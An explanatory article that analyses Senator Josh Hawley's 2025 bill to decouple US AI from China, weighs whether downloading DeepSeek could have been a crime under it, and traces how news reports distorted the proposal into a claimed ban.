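# Did Josh Hawley's Bill Mean 20 Years in Prison for Downloading DeepSeek?

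## What was Hawley's bill, and what did it prohibit?

In late January and early February 2025, journalists and social media users told Americans that they could go to prison for 20 years for downloading DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) model. The claim came from a bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican US senator from Missouri, introduced on 29 January 2025. The bill, which never became law, would have banned importing Chinese AI technology, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. A prosecutor could have read that ban to cover downloads.

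Hawley's bill, S. 321, is the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Decoupling means cutting the trade, research and investment that tie two economies together, and the bill has a prohibition for each. It has no legal force unless the House and Senate pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. It got as far as the Senate Judiciary Committee, which received it the day it was introduced. The American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills lists no co-sponsors and no later action (AIP, 2025).

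### DeepSeek and the last week of January 2025

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up founded in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that reportedly fully funds DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI.

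DeepSeek's low reported training cost was the surprise. The company said that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $5.6 million, while outside estimates for OpenAI's older GPT-4 run to about $79 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts called the comparison unfair because DeepSeek's figure covers only the rental of chips, not the cost of buying them.

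Investors were alarmed anyway. On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, as Aspan reported in *U.S. stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025). Shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent that day. The company lost roughly $600 billion in value and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 3 percent, according to McKenna (2025) in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's model "AI's Sputnik moment". Hawley introduced his bill on 29 January, two days after the shares fell.

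Senator Josh Hawley presented the bill as an answer to DeepSeek. His office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), described DeepSeek as a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" and recalled the fall in technology stocks. Hawley's argument was mostly about money, data and technology leaving the United States. "Every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI", he said, would eventually work against the country. In an X post the same day, reproduced by the Latin Times (2025), he asked why the country lets companies like Microsoft help China build DeepSeek, and wrote, "We should ban the transfer of AI technology to China immediately." Around the same time, he and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained that successive administrations had failed to update and enforce export controls, according to Futurism.

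The concern in all of these statements is that money, data and know-how are leaving the United States. Hawley gave no separate reason for banning imports of Chinese models, and neither the press release nor the post mentions prison or people who run Chinese models at home. The import ban takes up half a line in his office's three-point summary of the bill.

That summary is also narrower than the bill. It presents the research and investment bans as limits on American companies, but the bill applies them to any "United States person", which includes individual citizens and permanent residents. The name DeepSeek is prominent in the press release but does not appear in the bill.

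### What "downloading DeepSeek" can mean

People use the name DeepSeek for the company, its models and its app, so "downloading DeepSeek" can describe quite different acts.

A model of this kind is, in practice, a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. V3 has 671 billion of them. DeepSeek has published the weights of both V3 and R1 along with the code for running them, and R1's licence lets anyone copy the model, adapt it and sell the result. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without DeepSeek's involvement. But full-size R1 needs far more memory than a home computer has, so a hobbyist would more likely use one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek released with it, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's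 Llama families on answers from R1.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). DeepSeek has since published the weights of newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

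Installing the app puts only a small program on the user's phone. The model stays on DeepSeek's servers, which receive the user's questions and send back answers. The website works the same way, with nothing to install. Either way, DeepSeek collects a lot of data about the user, including chat history, IP address and keystroke patterns, and sends it to servers in China, according to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025). American chatbots collect a similar amount. A model running on the user's own hardware presumably sends DeepSeek nothing, a contrast that Tom's Hardware drew in *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*.

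The difference matters because Hawley's complaint and his import ban fit different people. People who use the app or the website send China the "gig of data" he complained about. Someone who runs the weights at home sends no data, and no money either, because the weights are free. But that person has most clearly brought Chinese AI into the United States, whether or not a court would call it importation.

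### Section 3: imports and exports

The claim about downloads rests on section 3(a), which prohibits "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The bill does not define importation. From the same date, section 3(b) prohibits exports of AI technology to China, re-exports there from third countries, and transfers within China.

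The bill's definition of AI technology covers nearly everything in computing. It includes any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Its examples include graphics processors, cloud-computing services, memory, hard drives, and any other hardware or software made or adapted to run AI. (It also lists the "tenor processing unit", evidently a slip for the tensor processing unit, a type of AI chip.) The definition of AI itself is almost as broad. Its last clause extends to any automated system, software or process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which, taken literally, would include a spreadsheet. R1's weights would almost certainly fall within these definitions. It is less clear whether downloading them counts as importing them.

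The import ban would have depended on where the technology was developed, regardless of whether its maker had links to the Chinese military or state, or whether anyone paid for it. Section 3 lists no exceptions, but its clause on civil penalties refers to licences, so the Commerce Department might have been able to grant them. The department would have had 90 days from enactment to issue regulations, so importers should have seen the detailed rules about three months before the ban took effect. Even if the bill had become law on the day Hawley introduced it, the ban would not have started until 28 July 2025.

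The export half of the bill would have gone well beyond existing controls, which covered particular grades of hardware. Section 3(b) would have stopped the export of anything that might help someone build AI, including hard drives. In 2022, the United States had restricted sales to China of certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H100. Nvidia then released a slower chip, the H800, and DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 2,048 of them. The United States added the H800 to the ban in October 2023.

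### Section 4: research

Section 4 would add a new chapter to the federal criminal code, title 18 of the US Code. The chapter would forbid a United States person from intentionally conducting AI research or development in China, or for, on behalf of or in collaboration with an "entity of concern". The ban would also cover work with a Chinese national acting for such an entity.

The bill defines "entity of concern" by category, with no list of named organisations. The term covers every university, laboratory and company organised under Chinese law, any company with its headquarters or main place of business in China, any company whose shares trade mainly on a Chinese exchange, and the Chinese government and Communist Party with all their branches. It would include a rice cooker manufacturer in Guangdong as well as DeepSeek. For this part of the bill, China includes Hong Kong and Macau.

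The ban covered research inside China even when no Chinese partner was involved, so an American company could not run its own AI laboratory there. Microsoft, which Hawley singled out on X, had long had one in Beijing.

A separate clause bars any United States person from intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China, or to or from an entity of concern. Because it covers receiving research as well as sending it, the ban is much broader than a rule against giving away secrets. An American professor who arranges to receive a dataset from a colleague at a Chinese university could be in breach, and the text has no exception for published or openly shared work. In 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group,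 called the bill "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China on AI. That seems a fair description of section 4. It is also the only prohibition for which the bill sets no delay, so it would have applied from enactment.

### Section 5: investment

Starting one year after enactment, section 5 prohibits a United States person from knowingly holding or managing an interest in certain Chinese AI firms, or lending to them. The ban includes indirect interests and derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on the firm's value. An American with money in a fund that owns shares in such a firm could therefore violate the ban.

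The ban is narrower than the ones on trade and research, because being a Chinese AI company is not enough to trigger it. The firm must do AI research or development, or make products that incorporate it, and it must also meet at least one of three further conditions:

- it assists China's military-civil fusion strategy, which the bill defines as the Communist Party's effort to mobilise non-military resources and expertise for military use;
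- it assists in the development of surveillance capabilities;
- it is "implicated in human rights abuses".

Americans could still have invested in a Chinese firm that makes translation software and meets none of these conditions. The bill does not specify how much assistance is enough, or which agency decides. It gives the president powers from sanctions law to carry out the section, and presumably those powers would have been used to settle the details. The section does not apply to a person who downloads a free model, since that does not involve buying a share of DeepSeek or lending it money.

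### Where the 20 years come from

The 20-year prison term comes from two older laws that the bill refers to for its penalties. The bill's own text doesn't specify a prison term.

Under section 3, a person who willfully breaks the import or export ban faces the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law on exports of sensitive goods and technology. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for that law, 50 U.S.C. 4819, allows a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, or both. Section 5 instead uses the penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American economic sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023) section for IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. 1705, sets the same maximums. Under both laws, criminal penalties apply only to willful violations, which roughly means that the person knew the conduct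 was unlawful. The 20 years is a statutory maximum and does not indicate what sentence a court would usually give.

Both laws also provide for civil penalties, which are fines without a criminal conviction or prison. The fine for exports rises with inflation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, lists the current amount on its *Penalties* web page.

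| Section of the bill | What it prohibits | Longest prison term | Largest criminal fine | Largest civil fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (penalties from ECRA) | Importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | 20 years, if willful | $1 million | $300,000 ($374,474 after inflation, as of January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| 4 (the bill's own penalties) | AI research in China or with entities of concern; transfers of research to or from them | None | $1 million for an individual, $100 million for an organisation | $1 million for an individual, $100 million for an organisation |
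| 5 (penalties from IEEPA) | Holding a stake in, or lending to, certain Chinese AI firms | 20 years, if willful | $1 million | $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

Section 4 carries no prison term, so it could not send someone to prison for downloading a Chinese model, even if a court treated the download as a transfer of research from China. But it has severe penalties besides the fine. Violators lose any licence, contract, grant or public benefit that a federal agency has awarded them, and they cannot receive federal financial assistance for five years. For a university laboratory that depends on federal grants, this could do more harm than the fine. The government can also sue for three times its damages and three times its legal costs. The bill also adds the offence to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", which can lead to deportation for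 people who are not citizens.

As the table also shows, the $100 million fine often reported alongside the 20 years belongs to section 4, on research. Futurism reported that companies could be fined that amount for importing Chinese AI technology, TechInformed (2025) attached it to downloading R1, and TechSpot applied it to research, investment and imports alike. The confusion is understandable, because section 4 is the only part of the bill that states dollar amounts, while the fines for imports are set in another statute. That statute caps the criminal fine at $1 million for both companies and individuals. Under section 3, a company could face $100 million only through the civil penalty, on a transaction worth at least $50 million, and DeepSeek offers R1 for free.

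## Would downloading DeepSeek have been a crime under the bill?

Downloading DeepSeek would quite possibly have been a crime in some cases. If someone had downloaded R1's weights from a server in China after the ban took effect, knowing that this was illegal, their main defence would have been that downloading a file is not "importation". Most DeepSeek users would have had better defences, because they got the weights from an American website or never had a copy of the model.

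To convict anyone under section 3(a), a prosecutor would have had to prove that the defendant willfully imported an item into the United States after the ban began, and that the item was AI technology developed or produced in China. The same penalties would have applied to anyone who willfully attempted or conspired to import such technology, or who helped someone else import it.

### Does the ban cover DeepSeek's models?

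Downloading DeepSeek would almost certainly have been a crime under the bill. In the text that the U.S. Senate published, "technology" includes any software developed or replicated "to function artificial intelligence". The grammar is odd, but the meaning is clear enough, and weights are what make the AI function. A defence lawyer could object that weights are numbers and not software, but that would probably fail because the same list also includes any "component", "system" or "related good, tool, or service". Ben Brooks, an AI policy specialist who commented on the bill, also argued that it clearly covers model weights.

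The bill also bans importing AI "intellectual property", which it defines as copyrighted works, American patents and trademarks, and trade secrets. This adds little in DeepSeek's case, because weights that anyone can download are no longer secret, and it is debatable whether copyright protects a file that a training process generated automatically. But a prosecutor would need to show only that the weights were "technology" or "intellectual property", and "technology" is easier to show.

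DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 in China, so their origin is clear. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the smaller R1 models that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, because they are partly Chinese and the bill does not say how much of the work has to happen in China.

For ordinary software, that omission could have caused a lot of trouble. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, counted the lines of code that American, Chinese and European organisations contribute to widely used AI projects. One of these, PyTorch, is an American library and the most popular tool for building neural networks. It contains code from researchers and engineers at Chinese organisations, as do NumPy, a mathematics library, and vLLM, a toolkit for running language models efficiently.

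On a strict reading, part of PyTorch is therefore technology "developed" in China. A court would more likely consider where the project as a whole came from, which would exclude PyTorch but not mmdetection, an image-recognition library that a Chinese organisation created and mostly maintains. A programmer might not know where either library came from. Gupta and Reddie point out that companies and government agencies still struggle to trace the origins of their code, even though the government began requiring lists of software components in 2021.

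### Is a download an "importation"?

The hardest part of the case to prove would have been that downloading DeepSeek's weights fell under the import ban. Brooks wrote that the ban would "conceivably" include it, and it is hard to be much more definite.

The natural reading of "importation" favours the prosecutor, because someone in Ohio who copies a file from a server in Hangzhou has brought a new copy into the country. The bill's list of technology supports this reading. It includes software and cloud-computing services, and the definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, none of which has to arrive in physical form. If "importation" covered only physical goods, the ban would miss the usual way software and know-how cross borders.

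The bill takes its definition of "export" from the Export Control Reform Act, where the word covers transmitting an item as well as shipping it. It would be strange if sending a model to Beijing were an export but downloading one from Beijing were not an import. Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that the government has argued that publishing information on the internet counts as an export, according to Neowin's *EFF responds to Republican bill that could jail citizens for downloading DeepSeek*.

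But the same comparison also helps the defence. Hawley's drafters borrowed definitions of "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" from the 2018 law but did not define "importation". A defence lawyer would say that the word therefore keeps its traditional meaning in trade law, which is about goods arriving at the border. Under the rule of lenity, courts should also resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

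The closest precedent is *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a Federal Circuit case about digital models of teeth. A company that makes dental aligners scanned patients' teeth in the United States and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan, which worked out how the teeth should move and sent digital models back over the internet. The American company then 3D-printed the models and moulded the aligners on them. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents. The International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing "articles", decided that the digital models were articles and that the affiliate had imported them.

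The court reversed that decision by two votes to one. It held that "articles" means "material things", relying on dictionaries from around the time Congress wrote the law and on the rest of the law. For example, customs officers can't seize a transmission at a port as they can a box. According to a summary by the law firm Finnegan, the dissenting judge objected that the commission could now block infringing data on a disc but not the same data sent online, which left the commission stuck in "technological antiquity".

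*ClearCorrect* would have helped a defendant who downloaded DeepSeek, but only as an analogy. The court was interpreting the word "articles", which does not appear in Hawley's import ban. The ban covers "technology or intellectual property", which plainly includes intangible things. The court also relied heavily on a system of tariffs and border seizures, while the bill punishes people afterwards with fines and prison. So the broader reading of "importation" looks somewhat stronger, though a judge could reasonably have chosen the narrower one. Bringing R1 home from China on a thumb drive would have been importation on either reading.

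### Did the person act "willfully"?

404 Media wrote that someone who "knowingly downloads" a Chinese model could face prison, but the bill's word is "willfully". A person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, here that the file is an AI model from China. To act willfully, they must normally also know that their conduct is illegal.

The leading case on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols in Ohio, promised to file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. The evidence showed that Bryan knew this was illegal, but not that he had heard of the federal law requiring gun dealers to have a licence. The court upheld his conviction because it was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful. By that standard, knowing that the government had banned downloads of Chinese AI would have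 been enough, even if the downloader had not read Hawley's bill.

The court has sometimes gone further and required proof that defendants knew the specific legal duty they were violating, as in cases about taxes and about splitting up cash transactions to avoid a reporting rule. It reasoned that these highly technical laws could catch people whose conduct seemed innocent. A lawyer for someone who had downloaded free software from a public website would surely have made the same argument.

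It would probably have failed, judging by how courts treat exports. The law firm Williams Mullen describes an arms export case, *United States v. Bishop*, in which a federal appeals court required only "general knowledge" that the conduct was illegal. The Justice Department's national security lawyers use the *Bryan* standard in export and sanctions cases, and the firm says the standard for import crimes is similar.

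Even the *Bryan* standard would have protected many people. Someone who had never heard of the ban could not have violated it willfully. Nor could someone who honestly believed that "importation" meant only physical goods, provided that the jury believed them. The vagueness of "importation" would therefore have made the first prosecutions harder, because defendants could have argued both that the law didn't cover downloads and that they hadn't thought it did. But if someone had shared an article about 20 years in prison for downloading DeepSeek, and then downloaded it after the ban began, prosecutors could have used the shared article as evidence of willfulness.

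### When would the ban have applied?

The ban would have applied only to imports from 180 days after enactment. Anyone who downloaded R1 before then, including in January 2025, would have committed no offence under section 3. They could also have kept using the model, because the section bans importing Chinese AI technology but not having or running it.

The Commerce Department's regulations, due by day 90, might have answered many of the questions above. The department could have said whether downloads count as imports, or set a minimum share of Chinese code for the ban to apply. But if the department had missed its deadline, the ban would still have started on day 180, and people would have had only the bill's text to guide them.

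### Five ways of using DeepSeek

How much this matters depends on what a person did. In each of the following hypothetical cases, the ban is in force and the user knows about it.

A prosecutor would have the strongest case against someone who downloaded the weights from a server in China. The bill covers the model, the model comes from China, and the user's own action brings a copy across the border. Only the meaning of "importation" is open to argument. The prosecutor could also try section 4's ban on transferring research, but violating that ban carries no prison term.

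Downloading the same file from a server in the United States is much safer, and is probably closer to what most hobbyists do, since they tend to get models from platforms like Hugging Face. The file entered the country when someone put it on the American server, so the later user only moves it within the United States. If that first upload happened before day 180, nobody imported the copy illegally. A prosecutor could argue that the whole journey from Hangzhou to the user's laptop is one importation, but that reads the word very broadly. The argument would be stronger if the user had asked someone else to bring the file in, because the bill also punishes conspiracy and helping. However, the user may not know where the server is, because a large platform can store copies in several countries and an American website could send the file from a machine abroad.

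The phone app is harder to classify. It is Chinese software that gives people access to an AI model, so it probably counts as AI technology even though it does not contain the model. An American who gets it from Apple's US store can make the same argument as someone who uses a mirror, if the store's servers are in the United States. But the app doesn't work without DeepSeek's computers in China, and the bill's definition of technology includes a "cloud-computing service" supplied to run AI. A prosecutor could argue that users import such a service every time they open the app. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, since people don't usually talk about importing a website. For someone who installed the app before the ban, an automatic update afterwards could also count as a new import, although it would be hard to call it willful.

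Someone who types a prompt into DeepSeek's website installs nothing. The argument about importing a cloud service applies here too, but it is no stronger. The export ban could also apply, because the prompt goes to China. A question about dinner is not AI technology in any ordinary sense. But the bill's definition of intellectual property includes any copyrighted work, and the ban covers any intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Read literally, that could cover a prompt containing a few original paragraphs, since they could be protected by copyright and DeepSeek could train a model on them. The same reading would make it a crime to email a short story to a friend in Beijing, so a court would probably look for a narrower one. A programmer who pastes their own AI code into the chat is at greater legal risk, because that is quite plainly sending AI software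 to China.

Tech.co's *No, Using DeepSeek Won't Land You in Jail… Yet* (2025) suggested that even a basic prompt could break the ban on aiding Chinese AI development, because the prompt might help DeepSeek improve its model. This argument seems weak because section 4 applies to people who intentionally conduct research or development or help with it, and it defines development as "creative and systematic work". A person who asks for a recipe is not doing such work, and normally doesn't intend to help DeepSeek do it. Tech.co itself thought the law was unlikely to reach someone looking up buffalo wings. It also linked the 20-year prison term to prompts, but that term is the penalty for breaking the trade ban in section 3.

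The safest option would have been to use a copy of R1 that an American company ran on American servers. The user would have imported nothing, their prompts would have stayed in the country, and any legal risk would have fallen on the company. If the company had obtained the weights before day 180, it could have kept offering the model, because section 3 doesn't ban use. Downloading a new version from DeepSeek after that would have been a problem, because it would have been a new import. The company could also have violated the export ban by offering the service to customers in China.

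### Fines for people who did not know

People who did not know they were breaking the law could still have faced a fine. Section 3 applies its civil penalties to any "person who violates a prohibition," with no requirement about their state of mind. The maximum fine is the greater of a flat amount and twice the value of the transaction. For a free model, the transaction value is zero, so the limit would have been the flat amount, which was $374,474 in January 2025.

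For most users, this was a more realistic legal risk than prison, though news reports covered it much less. It could have affected a student who downloaded R1 from a Chinese site without having heard of the ban, or a programmer whose computer automatically fetched a Chinese library needed by another program. The government would still have had to show that they imported something. The Commerce Department seems very unlikely to have pursued such people, but the bill would have left that to its discretion.

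### How long would a sentence be?

Hardly anyone convicted under section 3 would have received 20 years for a single download. Federal judges begin with sentencing guidelines, which they must consider but need not follow. The guidelines give each crime an offence level, and a table converts that level and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months in prison.

The bill would have created a new crime, so no sentencing guideline mentions it. The guideline for evading export controls is the obvious choice, since the bill's penalties come from export law. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2013 Guidelines Manual* (2013) sets the offense level for evading export controls at 26 if the controls were for national security, and 14 otherwise. For someone with no criminal record, level 14 means about 15 to 21 months in prison and level 26 means about 63 to 78 months, before adjustments such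 as the reduction for pleading guilty. In *United States v. Shih*, an appeals court decision that FindLaw reproduces, both sides agreed that this guideline governed a case about exporting microchips to China.

A prosecutor would presumably have called the import ban a national security control and asked for offence level 26. The defence would have replied that the guideline's drafters did not intend it to cover a chatbot anyone can download for free. Either way, the guideline range would have been far below the 20-year maximum.

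In a recent export case, a former employee of the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit research organisation, was sentenced to 20 months after pleading guilty to willfully exporting aviation software developed by the US Army, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Declines Prosecution of Company for Employee's Unlawful Export* (2025). The buyer was a Chinese university on the Commerce Department's list of restricted organisations. A hobbyist who downloaded a free chatbot would have had a good argument for a shorter sentence.

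### Objections about free speech

A defendant might also have argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. Two lawyers raised similar concerns, although their quoted remarks do not mention the amendment. Kevin Bankston told 404 Media that the bill had "deeply troubling implications for the future of online speech and freedom of scientific inquiry". Neowin reported that Walsh called it a threat to developing and publishing advances in AI, and worried especially about open projects outside the large technology companies. Publishing research is clearly speech, but a court would have had to answer the harder questions of whether a file containing billions of numbers is speech too, and whether Americans have a right to receive it from abroad.

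## How did a proposal come to be reported as a ban?

The claim changed in small steps over about a week. On 29 January 2025, Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI. By 5 February, a user of the Chinese social network Weibo had announced that the United States had banned downloads of DeepSeek. In between, most journalists called the bill a proposal somewhere in their articles, but the worst mistakes were often in headlines and opening sentences, which are all that many people see when someone shares a link.

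### The first reports

Hawley's office had announced the import ban without mentioning downloads or prison, so that story had to come from someone reading the bill. Ben Brooks, a Harvard research fellow who used to run public policy at the AI company Stability AI, was one of the first to write about it publicly, in a thread on X on Saturday 1 February. In the version TechSpot reproduced, the thread began, "Congress just tabled a bill that would *actually* kill open-source". Brooks went on to call the bill "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI". At least five news sites repeated that phrase over the following week, often alongside the same few facts.

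Brooks's opening post was about open-source AI. 404 Media, a technology news site, made the story about individuals, under the headline "Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek". In the more careful article, 404 Media wrote that someone who knowingly downloads a Chinese model "could" face up to 20 years in prison "should such a law pass". The line below the headline also included "could" and "up to".

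The headline correctly described the bill as a proposal, and the bill might well have covered some downloads. But the headline made it sound as if Hawley was targeting people who download DeepSeek, and it left out the doubt about whether a download counts as an import.

By the evening of Monday 3 February, users of the technology forum Slashdot were discussing 404 Media's story. About 40 minutes after the first comment, one of them pasted in the text of the import ban, including its 180-day delay, but concluded that the bill could ban all goods and services from China. That user had missed that the bill's definitions limit the ban to intellectual property that could contribute to AI.

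Two headlines on 4 February gave opposite impressions. The Indian news site Firstpost began its headline with *Download DeepSeek, go to jail for 20 yrs* (2025), which presented the maximum prison sentence as the expected one. The article itself used "could" and "up to", and noted that the penalties apply only to "willful" actions.

Tech.co ran the headline "No, Using DeepSeek Won't Land You in Jail… Yet". It gave the bill's number, introduction date and committee, so readers could look it up, and it doubted that the bill would pass in its current form. Its account of the penalties had problems, but the headline made clear that DeepSeek was not yet illegal.

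Later that week, TechInformed wrote that the bill, if it became law, "will prohibit" Americans from downloading models such as R1. A caption in the same article said such a download "would be illegal under the proposed bill". Both statements correctly describe the bill as a proposal, but they leave out any doubt about whether it covered downloads, which a court would have had to decide.

### From downloading to using, and from a bill to a law

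On Wednesday 5 February, the British newspaper The Independent changed the claim in two ways. Cuthbertson (2025), in *DeepSeek users in US could face million-dollar fine and prison time*, wrote about people "using" the app, whereas 404 Media had written about people downloading a model. The headline also ended with "under new law", although the first sentence called the bill "a newly proposed law".

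The more natural reading of "could face" is that the law already exists and the only uncertainty is whether it will be enforced, though a generous reader could take the phrase to mean that the bill might never become law.

Changing "downloading" to "using" made the claim apply to far more people, because few DeepSeek users download the weights and anyone with a phone can use the app. The legal case against app users would also have been much weaker, and none of these articles tried to make it.

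The word "download" probably contributed to reports of a ban, because it can apply to an app as well as a file of weights. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek warned that downloading DeepSeek from "mobile app stores" could lead to a long prison sentence, but added that experts considered the government unlikely to enforce the ban against the average American.

Journalists who had the bill's text also reported that it covered using Chinese AI. Neowin printed the import ban, the clause on willfulness and the penalties from the 2018 export law, but then said that citizens who "use" Chinese models could go to prison. Android Authority's *Using DeepSeek in the US?* (2025) correctly called the bill a "proposed law" in its headline and mentioned the 180-day delay, but still concluded that anyone "using or distributing" Chinese AI could be in violation.

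Some of the errors also show that writers were copying from each other. The bill's official title ends with "and for other purposes", a stock phrase in the titles of American bills. Cuthbertson misquoted it as "and for other persons". On 6 February UNILAD Tech, a site owned by a British social media publisher, printed the same misquotation in an article about a "new US law". Two writers are unlikely to have made that slip independently. UNILAD Tech probably took the line from The Independent, unless both took it from somewhere else.

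Gizchina's *1 Million Dollars Fine with Prison Time* (2025) looks like a looser rewrite of the same article. It covers nearly the same facts in nearly the same order but changes the wording, even in quotations. Cuthbertson's article quotes Texas governor Greg Abbott as saying that the state won't let the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure", while Gizchina quotes him as saying it won't let the party "take control of our state's data".

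Gizchina described a single bill as several laws in the second half of its headline, "New US Laws Target DeepSeek Users". The article's opening sentence also refers to "a new law", and the words "If the bill becomes law" do not appear until the list of penalties.

On 8 February the Philippine news site Inquirer.net went further. Its article, *US bill to penalize using DeepSeek, other Chinese AI* (2025), correctly has "bill" in the headline but opens by stating that Hawley "passed a bill". A single senator can't do that, and the writer may have meant "filed". The article took Brooks's comment from another website, Interesting Engineering. It also states that "The Debrief requires Chinese companies to share technological advancements" with the military. The Debrief is a news site, so a source citation seems to have become the subject of the sentence by mistake.

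### How the fines got mixed up

Many of these articles also applied the $100 million fine to imports or use, though the bill sets it for violations of its research ban. Cuthbertson and Android Authority both did this. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Downloading DeepSeek could land you a 20-year prison sentence, $1M fine* applied it to companies "using or importing Chinese AI". Inquirer.net reported fines "of from $1 million to $100 million", although $1 million is also a maximum in the bill.

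The mistake was avoidable. CoinGeek linked the $100 million fine to companies that collaborate with Chinese firms on AI or do research in China, as the bill does. Firstpost also wrote about "hefty fines" for companies that collaborate with Chinese universities or companies.

### The "tabled" mistake

Some journalists reported the bill as if it were law. Others misunderstood one word in Brooks's post and told readers that the bill might already be failing.

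To table a bill means to put it forward for discussion in British English, but usually means to set it aside in American English. A Senate vote to table something normally kills it. Brooks wrote that Congress had "just tabled a bill" and then warned what the bill would do, so Brooks clearly meant that someone had introduced it.

Futurism, which quoted Brooks, took "tabled" in the American sense, reporting that the bill "was tabled last week", which "often means a proposed new law has lost legislative steam". TechSpot included Brooks's post and, a few paragraphs later, reported as "good news for DeepSeek users" that the bill might die without a vote.

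In fact the bill was still with the Judiciary Committee, and AIP's tracker shows no vote to set it aside.

Citing Futurism, IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face $1M Fine or 20 Years in Prison* then reported that the bill's "introduction last week might indicate it's already stalled". The writer, or an editor, had apparently changed "tabled" back to its British meaning, "introduced", but kept the conclusion that Futurism drew from the American meaning, "postponed".

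FOX 10 Phoenix, a local television station in the United States, also made this mistake, reporting that the bill "has been tabled for now". TechInformed, which uses British spelling, quoted Brooks's sentence without drawing that conclusion.

The prediction was reasonable, because most bills die in committee. But readers got a false reason for it and the false impression that the Senate had already decided.

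### The false version

Chinese-language reports made their own changes. Around 5 February, the cryptocurrency news services ChainCatcher and Odaily ran nearly identical short items, both credited to the Chinese financial site Gelonghui. According to ChainCatcher's *The United States has proposed a new bill*, the bill "forbids Americans from downloading or using DeepSeek", and Odaily's item has almost the same sentence. The Taiwanese site BlockTempo added that the bill does this "explicitly", although the bill never mentions DeepSeek.

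All three attributed the proposal to "the U.S. Congress" before naming Hawley, which makes one senator's bill with no co-sponsors sound like the plan of the whole legislature. Brooks had used the same shorthand. The items were otherwise fairly good. They described the bill as a proposal and mentioned the risk of deportation for non-citizens, which most English-language reports left out.

The plainly false claim appeared on Weibo on 5 February. Radio Free Asia's *Has the US imposed nation-wide ban on DeepSeek?* (2025) quotes a post claiming that the United States had banned downloads of DeepSeek, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The post included an image of an article from Sina Finance, a large Chinese financial news site. According to that article, Congress "had already enacted legislation comprehensively banning AI models from China".

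The timing doesn't strongly support the idea that this grew out of The Independent's "new law" headline. Cuthbertson's article is time-stamped 5:43 a.m. in New York, which was 6:43 p.m. in Beijing, so the Weibo post from the same date may have come first. The short items from Gelonghui are a more likely influence, since "Congress proposed" could easily be misreported as "Congress enacted", but nothing proves that the person who wrote the post had seen them.

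The claim would also have seemed plausible to anyone following the news, because real bans had just come in. Texas had banned DeepSeek on government devices, the US Navy had told its members not to use it, and NASA had blocked it on agency devices and networks. Taiwan's premier had decided on 3 February to bar public agencies from using it. These rules applied to government staff or equipment, and none of them made members of the public liable to prison, but a headline about a DeepSeek ban doesn't always make that clear.

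Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, has a fact-checking team called the Asia Fact Check Lab. On 10 February the team rated the claim "False". It found that the United States had no nationwide ban on DeepSeek, that neither the House nor the Senate had passed Hawley's bill, and that the bill did not name DeepSeek.

Radio Free Asia's verdict was correct, but its article has some mistakes. It calls Hawley a senator from Iowa, when he represents Missouri. It also describes the import ban as a rule against American companies "buying" Chinese AI, although the ban would also have applied to individuals and to models that cost nothing. The article quotes the claim about 20 years in prison but never explains where the number came from, so a reader could easily have concluded that someone had invented it.

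### The story returns in May

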